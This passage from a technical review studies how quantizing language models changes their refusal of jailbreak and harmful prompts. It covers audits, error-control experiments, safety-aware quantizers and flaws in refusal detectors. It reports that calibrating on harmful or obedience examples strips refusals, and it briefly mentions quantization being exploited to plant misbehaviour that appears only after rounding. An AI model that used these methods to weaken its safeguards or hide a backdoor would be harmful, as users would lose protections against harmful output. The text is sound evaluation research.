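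Only Llama's change of −10.3 points and Qwen2.5's change of +6.2 are significant. Llama went from fulfilling 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts to 34.8%. It stopped fulfilling 54 of them and began to fulfil 13. Qwen2.5 went from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 new harmful replies and 33 that disappeared. The 8-bit builds from mlx-lm showed no significant shift in either setting.

The size of the Qwen2.5 shift is uncertain. Kaya, the only annotator, also labelled a sample of the forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them. The estimated shift from those labels is +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from +6.0 to +33.4. The judge's labels give a shift in the same direction but of a different size.

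Llama lost about a quarter as much likelihood as Qwen2.5 and had the larger shift by the judge's labels. But that comparison sets one model's free start against another's forced start, with different prompts. Comparing builds of a single model avoids the problem. These are the Qwen2.5 builds in the forced start:

| Qwen2.5-3B build | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
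| 8 bits | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| 4 bits, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| 4 bits, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

The MXFP4 build had by far the greatest likelihood loss, equivalent to a 30% rise in perplexity. It also failed to stop in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and invented the user's next message. Yet its shift in refusal was close to zero, whereas ranking the builds by likelihood would have predicted the worst refusal problem for this one.

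The change in refusal follows the loss of likelihood more closely in Llama's builds. In the free start, AWQ lost 0.032 nats and its refusal shifted by +1.0 points, the default build lost 0.038 and shifted by −10.3, GPTQ lost 0.043 and shifted by −5.2, and MXFP4 lost 0.069 and shifted by −16.0. MXFP4 had both the greatest loss and the largest shift, but the AWQ and default builds lost almost the same likelihood and their refusal shifts differed by 11 points.

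llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither model significantly (−1.2 points for Qwen2.5 in the forced start and +2.5 for Llama in the free start). It uses 5.00 bits per weight, the same as the Qwen2.5 build with groups of 32, which did shift. Kaya couldn't compare its likelihood loss with the others because it ran in different software.

Llama's drop also depended on the model generating its own first words. When Kaya supplied a short generic opening for the responses to the same jailbreak prompts, the shift was only −1.3 points and no longer significant. This fits the idea that the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses.

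### Different errors of the same size

Qwen2.5 and Llama may have shifted in opposite directions because of differences between the models themselves. Any damage of that size, whether or not it came from rounding, might make Llama refuse more and Qwen2.5 refuse less. Or the direction could depend on exactly which weights the quantizer rounded up and which it rounded down.

Two earlier studies tested the effects of artificial noise on language models. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) measured how safety changes as a model's weights move in random directions. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared quantization with noise of the same size on a word-prediction task. The noise harmed BLOOM models about as much as 8-bit quantization did, but it harmed LLaMA models much more than quantization did. Neither study tested whether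 quantization error affects refusal differently from noise of the same size.

Kaya did this by building artificial errors from the real one. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $E$ its rounding error, the quantized matrix is $W+E$. As a check, Kaya stored $W+E$ at 16 bits and ran it as an ordinary model. It shifted by +4.8 points for Qwen2.5 and −10.7 for Llama, close to the real builds, so the shifts come from the changed weights and not from the software that runs quantized files. The other versions were:

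- **Mirrored error**, $W-E$, which reverses the sign of every error. If a model simply leaned one way when damaged, its mirror would shift in the same direction as the real build.
- **Shuffled error**, which keeps the same error values within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights. If only the values mattered, the shift would survive the shuffling.
- **Gaussian error**, which is random noise with the same overall size in each row of the matrix. If only the size mattered, this would be enough to reproduce the shift.
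- **Rescaled error**, at half and twice the real size. If refusal broke down suddenly at some level of damage, the shift would jump instead of growing steadily.

Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian versions of each of the two models. For Llama in the free start, these six, the mirror and the MXFP4 build all lost nearly the same likelihood:

| Error added to Llama-3.2-3B | Likelihood loss | Shift (points) |
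|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 rounding | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Shuffled, version 1 | 0.067 | −7.3 |
| Shuffled, version 3 | 0.069 | −6.0 |
| Shuffled, version 2 | 0.066 | −1.0 |
| Gaussian, version 2 | 0.065 | +0.3 |
| Gaussian, version 3 | 0.061 | +0.8 |
| Mirrored | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Gaussian, version 1 | 0.067 | +6.5 |

Perplexity would not distinguish these models, but their compliance with jailbreak prompts differs by up to 22 points. Much of that difference is not due to chance in which prompts were sampled, since a single shift measured on 400 prompts has a margin of error of about four points.

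The six random errors changed refusal by an average of −1.1 points in Llama and +0.4 in Qwen2.5, and both intervals include zero. This suggests that damage of this size has no general tendency to move refusal in one direction. The mirrors also support this. Refusal shifted by −3.0 points in Qwen2.5's mirror and +3.7 in Llama's, each in the opposite direction to the real build. Neither shift is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the shift in its real build.

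The evidence for Llama is less clear-cut. The shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and the Gaussian versions averaged +2.5. Perhaps some of the effect remains after shuffling because the errors in each group still add up to the same total, but Kaya did not test this. The part of Llama's shift that did not reverse in the mirror was −3.3 points, with an interval from −6.6 to 0.0, so a general lean could account for up to about a third of the shift.

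The controls also don't show that rounding is worse than random noise. Llama's six random shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average, so another random error of the same size might occasionally do as much. Qwen2.5's real build stands out more, at nearly three standard deviations. Quantizing a model produces one of many possible errors, whose effects on refusal vary widely, and a publisher can't tell from the likelihood loss which effect their build has.

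This helps explain why audits disagree. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 and 21 points less than the original. In Kaya's audit, the AWQ build of the same model barely changed, and the GPTQ build complied less. Different builds of one model have different rounding errors, so there was no strong reason to expect the same result. The audits also used different prompts and software.

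Kaya also measured how similar the quantizers' errors are, using the cosine, which is 1 for errors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama, GPTQ's error had a cosine of 0.32 with the default build's and produced about half the shift. MXFP4's error had a cosine of only 0.07 with the default's but produced a larger shift, so quite different errors can shift a model in the same direction.

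### Half the error, half the shift

The rescaled versions show how the shift grows with the error. Here −1 is the mirror and 1 is the real build.

| Multiple of the real error | Llama loss | Llama shift | Qwen2.5 loss | Qwen2.5 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.061 | +3.7 | 0.131 | −3.0 |
| ½ | 0.005 | −5.8 | 0.033 | +2.7 |
| 1 | 0.038 | −10.3 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| 2 | 0.224 | −17.8 | 0.855 | +10.7 |

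Compliance changes almost linearly with error, with no sign of a safe range followed by a sudden failure. Each additional unit of error lowers compliance by about 7.2 points for Llama and raises it by about 4.6 points for Qwen2.5.

Halving the error removed about half of the shift, but it cut the likelihood loss by a factor of more than four for Qwen2.5 and nearly eight for Llama. The Llama model with half the error lost only 0.005 nats per token, which raised its perplexity by 0.5%, yet it complied 5.8 points less than the original (95% interval −9.2 to −2.2).

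Kaya thinks a perplexity check would probably miss a loss that small, but that depends on how the check compares the models. In llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B, each perplexity has a stated uncertainty of about 0.6%, so someone comparing two printed figures would treat a 0.5% difference as noise. Comparing the models' predictions on the same tokens reduces the uncertainty on the perplexity ratio to about 0.03%, which would make the difference obvious. Even then, few people would reject the build, since perplexity on Wikipedia text rises by 0.35% for Q6_K and 0.9% for Q5_K_M, and most people consider both builds very close to the original.

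The half-error file shows what likelihood can miss, but no quantizer produces such a file.

### From likelihood loss to KL divergence

Kaya did not report KL divergence, but the likelihood loss comes close to it. As with the perplexity ratio, the two would be equal on average if the text had been sampled from the original model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that an estimate from a limited sample can still be negative, although the true KL divergence can't. This can happen because a build may by chance give the sampled texts higher probabilities than the original model does.

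Kaya's original models used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, so the loss covers only those tokens. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a build gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.023 nats. On greedy text only the first token counts, so the loss is $\log(0.6/0.7)=-0.154$, an apparent improvement. A build that has only become more confident can therefore look better than the original by this measure.

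Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used a similar shortcut when they trained a small translation model to imitate a large one. They replaced the large model's distribution over translations with one high-scoring translation. This worked well in practice, although the translation found by greedy decoding had only 1.3% of the probability for German to English. For individual tokens, the approximation is closer in Kaya's models. The chosen tokens had a geometric mean probability between 72% and 86%, so the greedy token usually accounts for most of the distribution.

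The same expansion that Felicio used for KL divergence shows what greedy text changes. If an error of multiple $a$ moves each logit by $a\,\Delta z$, the loss on a token $x$ is approximately

$$a\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z]-\Delta z(x)\big)+\frac{a^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

On sampled text, the first term averages to zero, leaving the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the error. On greedy text, some of the first term can remain. It changes sign when the error does, so averaging a build's loss with its mirror's should mostly remove it. For Llama, this average is (0.038 + 0.061)/2, or about 0.05 nats, which is a rough estimate of the real build's KL divergence on harmless replies. The half-error model would have a quarter of that, about 0.012 nats. That is more than twice its measured likelihood loss but still small, and similar to the 0.011 for the Q5_K_M build of Llama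 3 8B on Wikipedia text.

As quantization error shrinks, the shift in refusal shrinks more slowly than the likelihood loss, for the same reason that token flips do. If the rounding error moves the refusal margin by a similar amount on every prompt, the shift is proportional to the square root of KL divergence, so a build with a quarter of the divergence still has half the shift. Reversing the sign of a small error barely changes the divergence but reverses the direction of the shift, so no threshold on KL divergence can distinguish a build that refuses more from one that refuses less.

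### Llama also refused more harmless prompts

A build that complies with fewer jailbreak prompts is safer if it has become better at recognising harm. To check whether it had, Kaya used 210 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They come from the same collection as the harmful ones, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, and at least three people had judged each of them harmless.

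The original Llama model refused 9.5% of these prompts in full or in part, and its 4-bit build refused 15.2%, a rise of 5.7 points. On XSTest's harmless prompts, which are not disguised as jailbreaks, the refusal rate fell by only 0.4 points. The 4-bit build seems more likely to refuse prompts written in the jailbreak style, regardless of the request.

The two sets of results fit a uniform push towards refusal surprisingly well. If the margins of the harmful and the harmless jailbreak-style prompts each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the refusal rates place the two groups' averages 1.44 standard deviations apart in the original and 1.42 apart in the build. Both groups moved towards refusal by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. By this calculation, the build distinguished the two groups about as well as the original did, but refused more prompts in both.

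The evidence for the harmless prompts is weaker than for the harmful ones. Kaya had not registered this comparison in advance, the rise is 12 prompts, and its interval runs from +1.4 to +10.0 points. Qwen3's 4-bit build showed the opposite pattern. It refused the harmless jailbreak-style prompts 8.6 points less often and complied slightly more with the harmful ones.

Severe damage can make a model largely lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which Llama's 4-bit build kept. When Xu and colleagues quantized Mistral 7B's cache to 2 bits, the model refused 70.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.2%, and answered 68.6% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

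### Which uses of a metric survive

Checking likelihood was still enough to identify badly damaged builds. One of Kaya's builds, a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5, lost 9.3 nats per token because the conversion had failed, and a loss that large would be impossible to miss.

Among usable builds, likelihood loss poorly predicted which ones had changed most in refusal. The usable Qwen2.5 build with the greatest loss showed almost no change. The ranking was better for Llama, but with so few builds, that could easily be luck. A test of coding or general knowledge might have ranked the builds differently, but Kaya ran no task benchmark.

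For Llama, a publisher who wanted to skip the safety test when KL divergence is low would need a very low threshold. By the fitted slope, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.004 nats to keep the shift in refusal within two points, and under the half-error model the limit may be closer to 0.0015. The 8-bit build of Llama 3 8B has a divergence of 0.0014 on Wikipedia text, so a publisher who followed the stricter limit might have to give up 4-bit builds. Even that limit is based on one error in one model, and a different error could shift refusal more at the same divergence.

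The case against the metric has an important gap, because Kaya's three models, none with more than about four billion parameters, don't include a clear example of a build that loses refusals at a negligible likelihood loss. Llama shifted a lot at a tiny likelihood loss, but towards refusal. Qwen2.5 shifted towards harmful content, but that build had lost enough likelihood to raise perplexity by 15%, which a careful publisher might have questioned. At half the error, Qwen2.5 still complied 2.7 points more, but the interval includes zero. The symmetry between an error and its mirror still gives good reason to expect that some build will lose refusals at a negligible likelihood loss.

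## Can a quantizer improve safety without changing perplexity?

If rounding errors of the same size can raise or lower refusal, a quantizer might be able to choose an error that preserves it. Several research groups have tried this, and their results also test how well the metrics predict safety. Suppose two procedures quantize the same model to the same number of bits and reach the same perplexity, but one build is safer. Even one such pair would show that perplexity isn't a sufficient predictor of safety, because anyone who knew only the perplexity would have to make the same forecast for both builds.

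A pair of builds is convincing only if the safety test measures refusal and the safer build doesn't simply refuse more of everything. Researchers have published comparisons for at least four safety-aware methods, and each fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Moving away from the pretrained model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed the objective that the quantizer minimises. (PTQ, or post-training quantization, means rounding a finished model.) They used 4 bits for both weights and activations, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. Quantizers that work at this precision often multiply a layer's weights $W$ by a matrix $T$ and its activations $X$ by the inverse:

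$$Y=WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

Applying $T$ leaves the output $Y$ unchanged before rounding but changes how the numbers round. The quantizer can therefore adjust $T$ to meet a chosen objective, usually matching the original model's outputs as closely as possible.

Wee and colleagues argue that matching the original model is the wrong goal because it treats all tokens equally, while safety training changed the probabilities of relatively few. KL divergence actually gives more weight to tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, but it ignores which probabilities safety training changed. Wee and colleagues also argue that matching the whole vocabulary on a small sample overfits to rare tokens.

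Their alternative, the contrastive alignment loss, uses a third model, the pretrained one from which developers made the chat model. Write $p_{FT}$ for the chat model's distribution, $p_{PT}$ for the pretrained model's and $p_Q$ for the build's. The procedure is:

1. For each position in the calibration text, find the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most probable. Call this set $S_{top}$.
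2. Find the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat model and the pretrained model. Call this set $S_{diff}$.
3. Rescale each model's probabilities to sum to one within each set, and calculate

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{FT}^{S_{top}}\,\|\,p_Q^{S_{top}}\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{PT}^{S_{diff}}\,\|\,p_Q^{S_{diff}}\big)$$

4. Adjust $T$ to lower the average loss, then round the weights with GPTQ.

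The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained model, with $\alpha$ set to 0.75. The calibration text is 128 samples from WikiText-2, so calibration uses no harmful requests.

This loss doesn't aim to reproduce the original. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. The chat model gives refusal a probability of 0.6 and the pretrained model gives it 0.5. If the build gives it $q$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

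$$-0.225\log q-0.025\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=0.9$. The loss therefore favours a build that exaggerates the effect of safety training over one that preserves it. If the pretrained model gave refusal only 0.2, the loss would keep falling as $q$ approached 1. The paper's appendix claims that a version with $\alpha=1$ and the full vocabulary is lowest when the build matches the chat model, but that version has no minimum if the chat and pretrained models differ. When Wee and colleagues tried it, perplexity rose to 69,031.

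### Higher safety scores at slightly worse perplexity

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The four quantized builds differ only in the objective. Squared error measures how far a build's outputs are from the chat model's, and SafetyBench is the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge that Kharinaev and colleagues also used.

| Version | Perplexity | Squared error | MMLU | SafetyBench |
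|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16 bits | 6.14 | – | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Chat, 16 bits | 7.23 | – | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Minimise squared error | 8.37 | 0.437 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| Minimise KL | 8.28 | 0.449 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| Minimise KL, top tokens only | 8.29 | 0.457 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 0.456 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

The last two builds have almost identical squared error and MMLU scores, and their perplexities differ by 1.4%, but the contrastive build scores 2.6 points higher on SafetyBench. A publisher choosing by perplexity would have picked the other build, which was made by minimising KL divergence and recovers less of the lost safety score. Wee and colleagues did not report the finished builds' KL divergence.

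The pretrained model predicts Wikipedia better than the chat model but scores 12 points lower on SafetyBench. A quantized chat model that became more like the pretrained model could therefore improve its perplexity while losing its safety training. KL divergence from the original chat model would at least detect this change.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because Wee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the number of tokens using this model and this benchmark. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, perplexity was 8.40 and the safety score was 58.1%. At 0.75 they were 8.41 and 60.1%, and at 1 the safety score fell to 59.0%. Choosing the best setting from scores this uneven tends to overstate the gain. On Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, the contrastive build beat the best ordinary method by only 0.8 and 0.3 points.

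The two-point difference in SafetyBench scores is still evidence against perplexity as a predictor of safety, because the builds' perplexities are within about 0.1% of each other. SafetyBench has more than 11,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't easily explain the difference.

Wee and colleagues tested six ordinary quantizers on Llama 3.1 8B. Their results suggest that perplexity and safety are related for these quantizers, although they describe the two as decoupled. Ranking the builds by perplexity gives almost the same order as ranking them by SafetyBench score. The builds range from one with a perplexity of 8.29 and a score of 57.5% to two broken ones with perplexities above 60 and scores below 38%.

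None of these scores measures refusal. In Kharinaev and colleagues' control experiment, removing a model's refusals left its SafetyBench score unchanged. Wee and colleagues' only evidence on refusal is a plot for Qwen2 7B, in which their build resisted AdvBench's harmful requests better than the ordinary builds. Its perplexity was 8.23, compared with 8.18 for the best ordinary build. This is the closest result to the ideal pair, but it covers only one model.

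### Ten examples of calibration text

Some quantizers fine-tune the model on the calibration text as they round its weights, so the text can directly change its behaviour. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on Llama 2 7B Chat. The calibration text was either ordinary conversations, ten examples that encourage obedience without harmful content, or ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The original model's rate was 0.3%.

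| Version | Ordinary text | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM, 4 bits | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT, 4 bits | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA, 4 bits | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuned at 16 bits | – | 68.2% | 50.0% |

The last row, which involved no rounding, shows that fine-tuning did most of the damage in the second and third columns. Chen and colleagues did not run this control with ordinary text, so the 17–42% in the first column could come from rounding, fine-tuning or both. All the tests told the model to follow the user's instructions, but the one for the second column demanded absolute obedience, so that column isn't directly comparable with the others.

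They didn't report perplexity or KL divergence, but they measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a build's replies with a reference model's. After calibration on 100 harmful examples, the LLM-QAT build fulfilled 93.8% of harmful requests, while its AlpacaEval win rate was 66.5%, compared with 71.4% for the original. A publisher might accept a five-point drop for a file about a quarter of the size, without suspecting that the model had almost stopped refusing harmful requests.

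### Training a build on the original's replies

Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' own method, repairs a finished build:

1. Give each calibration prompt to the original and the build. Label the original's reply $y_w$ as preferred and the build's reply $y_l$ as rejected.
2. Score each weight by the size of the weight times the gradient of the loss, an estimate of how much the model's replies depend on it. Select the top 60%, and repeat the selection every 1,000 training steps.
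3. Train a correction to the selected weights that makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. Round the correction to the build's precision and add it to the build.

Step 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training chat models. With $\pi_Q$ for the corrected build, $\pi_{Q^0}$ for the build before correction, $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\beta$ for a constant, the loss is

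$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w|x)}{\pi_{Q^0}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l|x)}{\pi_{Q^0}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over the prompts $x$.

With the same 100 harmful requests, the Q-resafe build fulfilled 14.1% and the LLM-QAT build fulfilled 93.8%. Both files were 3.5 GB, and their AlpacaEval win rates were 68.5% and 66.5%. The large difference in safety is less surprising given that LLM-QAT trained on harmful answers, while Q-resafe trained on the original model's replies.

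Quality and safety both improved when the calibration text was ordinary conversations. The original model scored 6.65 on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates replies from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights corrected | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| All | 1.6% | 7.3 |

The safest build also had the highest MT-Bench score, so this experiment isn't evidence against using quality scores to choose a build. Its score was also higher than the original model's, which suggests that the training improved the model's replies in general. Training only selected weights mainly saved computing time. Ordinary DPO on a QLoRA build reached the same 2.4% attack success rate as Q-resafe but took about three times as many GPU hours.

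KL divergence might have tracked this repair well. The training used ordinary conversations as prompts and the original model's replies as the preferred ones, so it probably moved the quantized model closer to the original overall and may have restored refusals along with other behavior.

### Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start from a different problem. A company fine-tunes a chat model on its own data, some of it harmful, and the model loses refusals before anyone quantizes it. Q-realign tries to restore them during rounding:

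1. Run 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts through the chat model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer, train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from the layer's average activations. In tests on prompts held back from training, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate at every layer.
2. Quantize the fine-tuned model with adjustable scaling and clipping, which control how its numbers round.
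3. For harmless calibration prompts, adjust these settings to keep each layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's.
4. For harmful ones, adjust them to push the activations deeper into the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

If $\hat h$ is a layer's quantized activation vector and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's parameters, step 4 minimises

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w\cdot\hat h+b)}\big)$$

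which shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain that the prompt is harmful. Like the geometric account of refusal, the method assumes that a model's response to harm depends on particular directions in its activations.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on instructions of which 10% were harmful. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of AdvBench requests and scored 48.3% on MMLU. After they quantized it to 8 bits with Q-realign, it gave harmful replies to 8.7% of the requests and scored 47.8% on MMLU. They kept the other methods they tested at full precision, so they did not compare Q-realign with another quantizer.

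A side experiment by Tan and colleagues is a better test. Normally, 75% of their calibration prompts are harmful. Reducing that share to 50%, with precision and everything else unchanged, left MMLU at 47.7% but raised the rate of harmful replies from 8.7% to 15.8%. A publisher checking MMLU would have had no reason to prefer the safer build. They did not report perplexity or KL divergence, either of which might have distinguished the two builds.

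A low rate of harmful replies can also be misleading. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rate fell to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing, and the replies became less coherent. Calibrating only on harmful prompts had a similar effect, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the model degenerating rather than becoming safer.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

A quantizer can also protect refusal without any training, by leaving the weights that matter most to it unrounded. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight $\theta$ by

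$$\mathrm{score}(\theta)=I_{safe}(\theta)-\beta\,I_{gen}(\theta)$$

where each $I$ is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that weight. $I_{safe}$ uses AdvBench and $I_{gen}$ uses ordinary instructions, so a high score marks a weight that affects safety more than general ability. The method calculates a similar score for fairness, adds the two, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

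| Model and test | Original | AWQ | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval win rate | 70.7% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HEx-PHI attack success | 12.7% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval win rate | 66.8% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HEx-PHI attack success | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |

The protected builds were safer at similar quality, but they are much larger, averaging 11.2 bits per weight with 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4. The HEx-PHI gains are also small, at 12 of 300 prompts for Qwen and 5 for Llama. The paper reports no perplexity or KL divergence.

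The Korean result probably isn't a real improvement in safety. A judge classed 58% of the original Llama's Korean replies as invalid and 26% as unsafe. Even if protection had made every unsafe reply safe, the safe share would have reached only about 42%, so at least 24 points of the gain came from replies that had been invalid. It's also odd that a build with most of its weights unchanged would be so much safer than the original. A difference in how the tests were run could explain this, or a rounding error that happened to increase refusals.

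Protecting more weights didn't help. Llama's HEx-PHI attack success rate was 7.3% with 60% of the weights protected, 7.0% with 40% and 6.7% with 20%. Q-resafe's rule for choosing weights, tested at 20% with the same number of bits, did worse on HEx-PHI (9.3% against 6.7%) but better on a second set of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%). The choice of weights therefore seems to matter.

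Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ without training, protecting the safety-critical weights by keeping them at 16 bits. They sampled replies to harmful requests from Llama 2 7B Chat with six different settings. Ordinary AWQ raised the attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points. With protection, the rate was never more than 1.3 points above the original model's, and MT-Bench scores were nearly identical at 6.52 and 6.51. Protection preserved the original model's safety rather than adding to it, but if they protected their usual 60% of weights, it used an average of about 11 bits per weight.

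### Refusals of harmless requests

None of the four papers reports an over-refusal test such as XSTest, so it is unclear whether their safer builds also refuse more harmless requests. They might, because the contrastive loss can favour a build that refuses more than the original, and Q-realign pushes the model towards refusing harmful prompts while using only 50 harmless prompts to preserve its other behaviour.

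AlpacaEval is a partial check, because a model that refused many ordinary requests would lose comparisons. The protected Llama build won slightly more often than the AWQ build, so it can't have started refusing many of them. But few AlpacaEval prompts sound dangerous, and in Kaya's experiment, Llama's 4-bit build refused more harmless prompts only when they were written like jailbreaks.

### Does added safety training spoil the comparison?

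Someone who relies on perplexity could object that these methods add safety training. If so, their results show that a quantizer can change safety independently of perplexity, but they don't show that ordinary rounding does.

The objection is valid for Q-resafe, which is preference training, and for Q-realign, which gives the quantizer harmful prompts and a target for them. It is weaker against weight protection, which involves no training but does use harmful requests to choose which weights to protect. The contrastive loss falls in between. It uses no safety examples and can only choose among roundings of the same model, but the pretrained model determines the direction of the adjustment.

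The reason two builds differ doesn't matter to the narrow question of whether perplexity is enough to predict safety, because a person who downloads a build may see its perplexity but not the objective that produced it. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have also exploited quantization to make a model misbehave only once it is quantized.

The objection matters more for estimating how often perplexity fails to predict safety in practice. Ordinary quantizers try to match the original model, so the same improvements may help both perplexity and safety, as they did for the six ordinary quantizers on Llama 3.1 8B. Evidence that ordinary rounding changes safety without much change in perplexity has to come from ordinary builds. Kadadekar's nine hidden dangers are ordinary builds, but that audit did not measure perplexity. Kaya did measure likelihood, and found that the natural rounding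 errors in Llama's 4-bit build shifted refusal with little loss.

If publishers adopt safety-aware quantizers, perplexity will become harder to interpret, because a correlation measured on ordinary builds may not hold for builds whose makers accepted slightly worse perplexity in return for more refusals.

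## How much of the measured safety change is measurement error?

Perplexity or KL divergence can look like a poor predictor of safety because of errors in the safety score, which comes from applying a judge model or a list of phrases to a few hundred replies. If quantization changes how often the judge makes mistakes, the score is biased. It may then hide a real safety change, or show a false one that perplexity did not predict. The score is also noisy, because tiny differences flip individual replies in both directions, and with few prompts the flips may not cancel out. This noise mostly weakens whatever correlation exists.

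### Errors that change with precision

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge separate detector errors that are fairly harmless from those that mislead. Let $\pi$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of real refusals that a detector labels as refusals, and $c$ the share of other replies that it labels correctly. The measured rate is then $m=s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)$. Write $f$ for the original, $q$ for the build and $\Delta$ for the change from one to the other. Their equation for the measured change then becomes

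$$\Delta m=(s_f+c_f-1)\,\Delta\pi+\pi_q\,\Delta s-(1-\pi_q)\,\Delta c$$

The first term is the true change, shrunk by the detector's ordinary errors. If $s$ and $c$ are both 95%, a real fall of 10 points is measured as 9. As long as the detector does better than chance, this term can't show a change when there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

The other two terms can change the measured refusal rate even when the true rate stays the same. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after quantization, but the quantized model words its refusals differently, and $s$, the share of refusals that are detected, drops from 95% to 85%. The measured refusal rate falls from 86% to 77%. If perplexity stayed steady, a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had missed a nine-point loss in safety.

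In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compressed the key-value cache of Qwen2.5-3B by discarding 70% of its entries after a long stretch of filler text. On 200 harmful prompts, a search for refusal phrases gave a refusal rate of 98.0% before compression and 80.5% after. A trained classifier gave 99.0% and 99.5% for the same replies. A human annotator checked 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies declined to help without using a standard refusal phrase. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50%, so the phrase search alone would have suggested that safety had failed without a visible loss of capability.

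Discarding cache entries caused that mismatch. With the full cache, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights changed the phrase-search score by one point and the classifier score by half a point.

### Checking a detector against people

Abbas and colleagues tested whether weight quantization also changes a refusal detector's errors. They gave AdvBench's 520 harmful requests to eight chat models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their original detector searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases. It missed refusals from one model family that uses a curly apostrophe, and refusals that followed a long preamble. A corrected detector fixes both problems.

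Two people then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench requests. By their labels, the original detector found 33.3% of the refusals in the AdvBench replies, and the corrected one found 80.0%. The 33.3% figure exaggerates the problem because the researchers deliberately included 20 known failures in the sample. Outside those 20, the original detector found 60%. Across all the AdvBench replies, it flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected version did.

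The human labels aren't very reliable either. Before the researchers resolved the disagreements, the annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

To estimate the true change, the researchers sorted all the replies into four groups by their labels from the corrected detector and from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They used the human labels to calculate the rates of refusal and harm in each group, then weighted those rates by the group's size at each precision.

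| Measure | Change from 16 to 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected phrase detector | −4.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuard classifier | −4.2 |
| Refusals, calibrated to human labels | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, calibrated to human labels | +2.6 |

Only about 1.1 of the 4.7 points are detector error. Another 1.0 comes from replies that neither refuse nor give harmful help, which small models produce fairly often. Counting every lost refusal as a new harmful answer would overstate the harm by about 80%.

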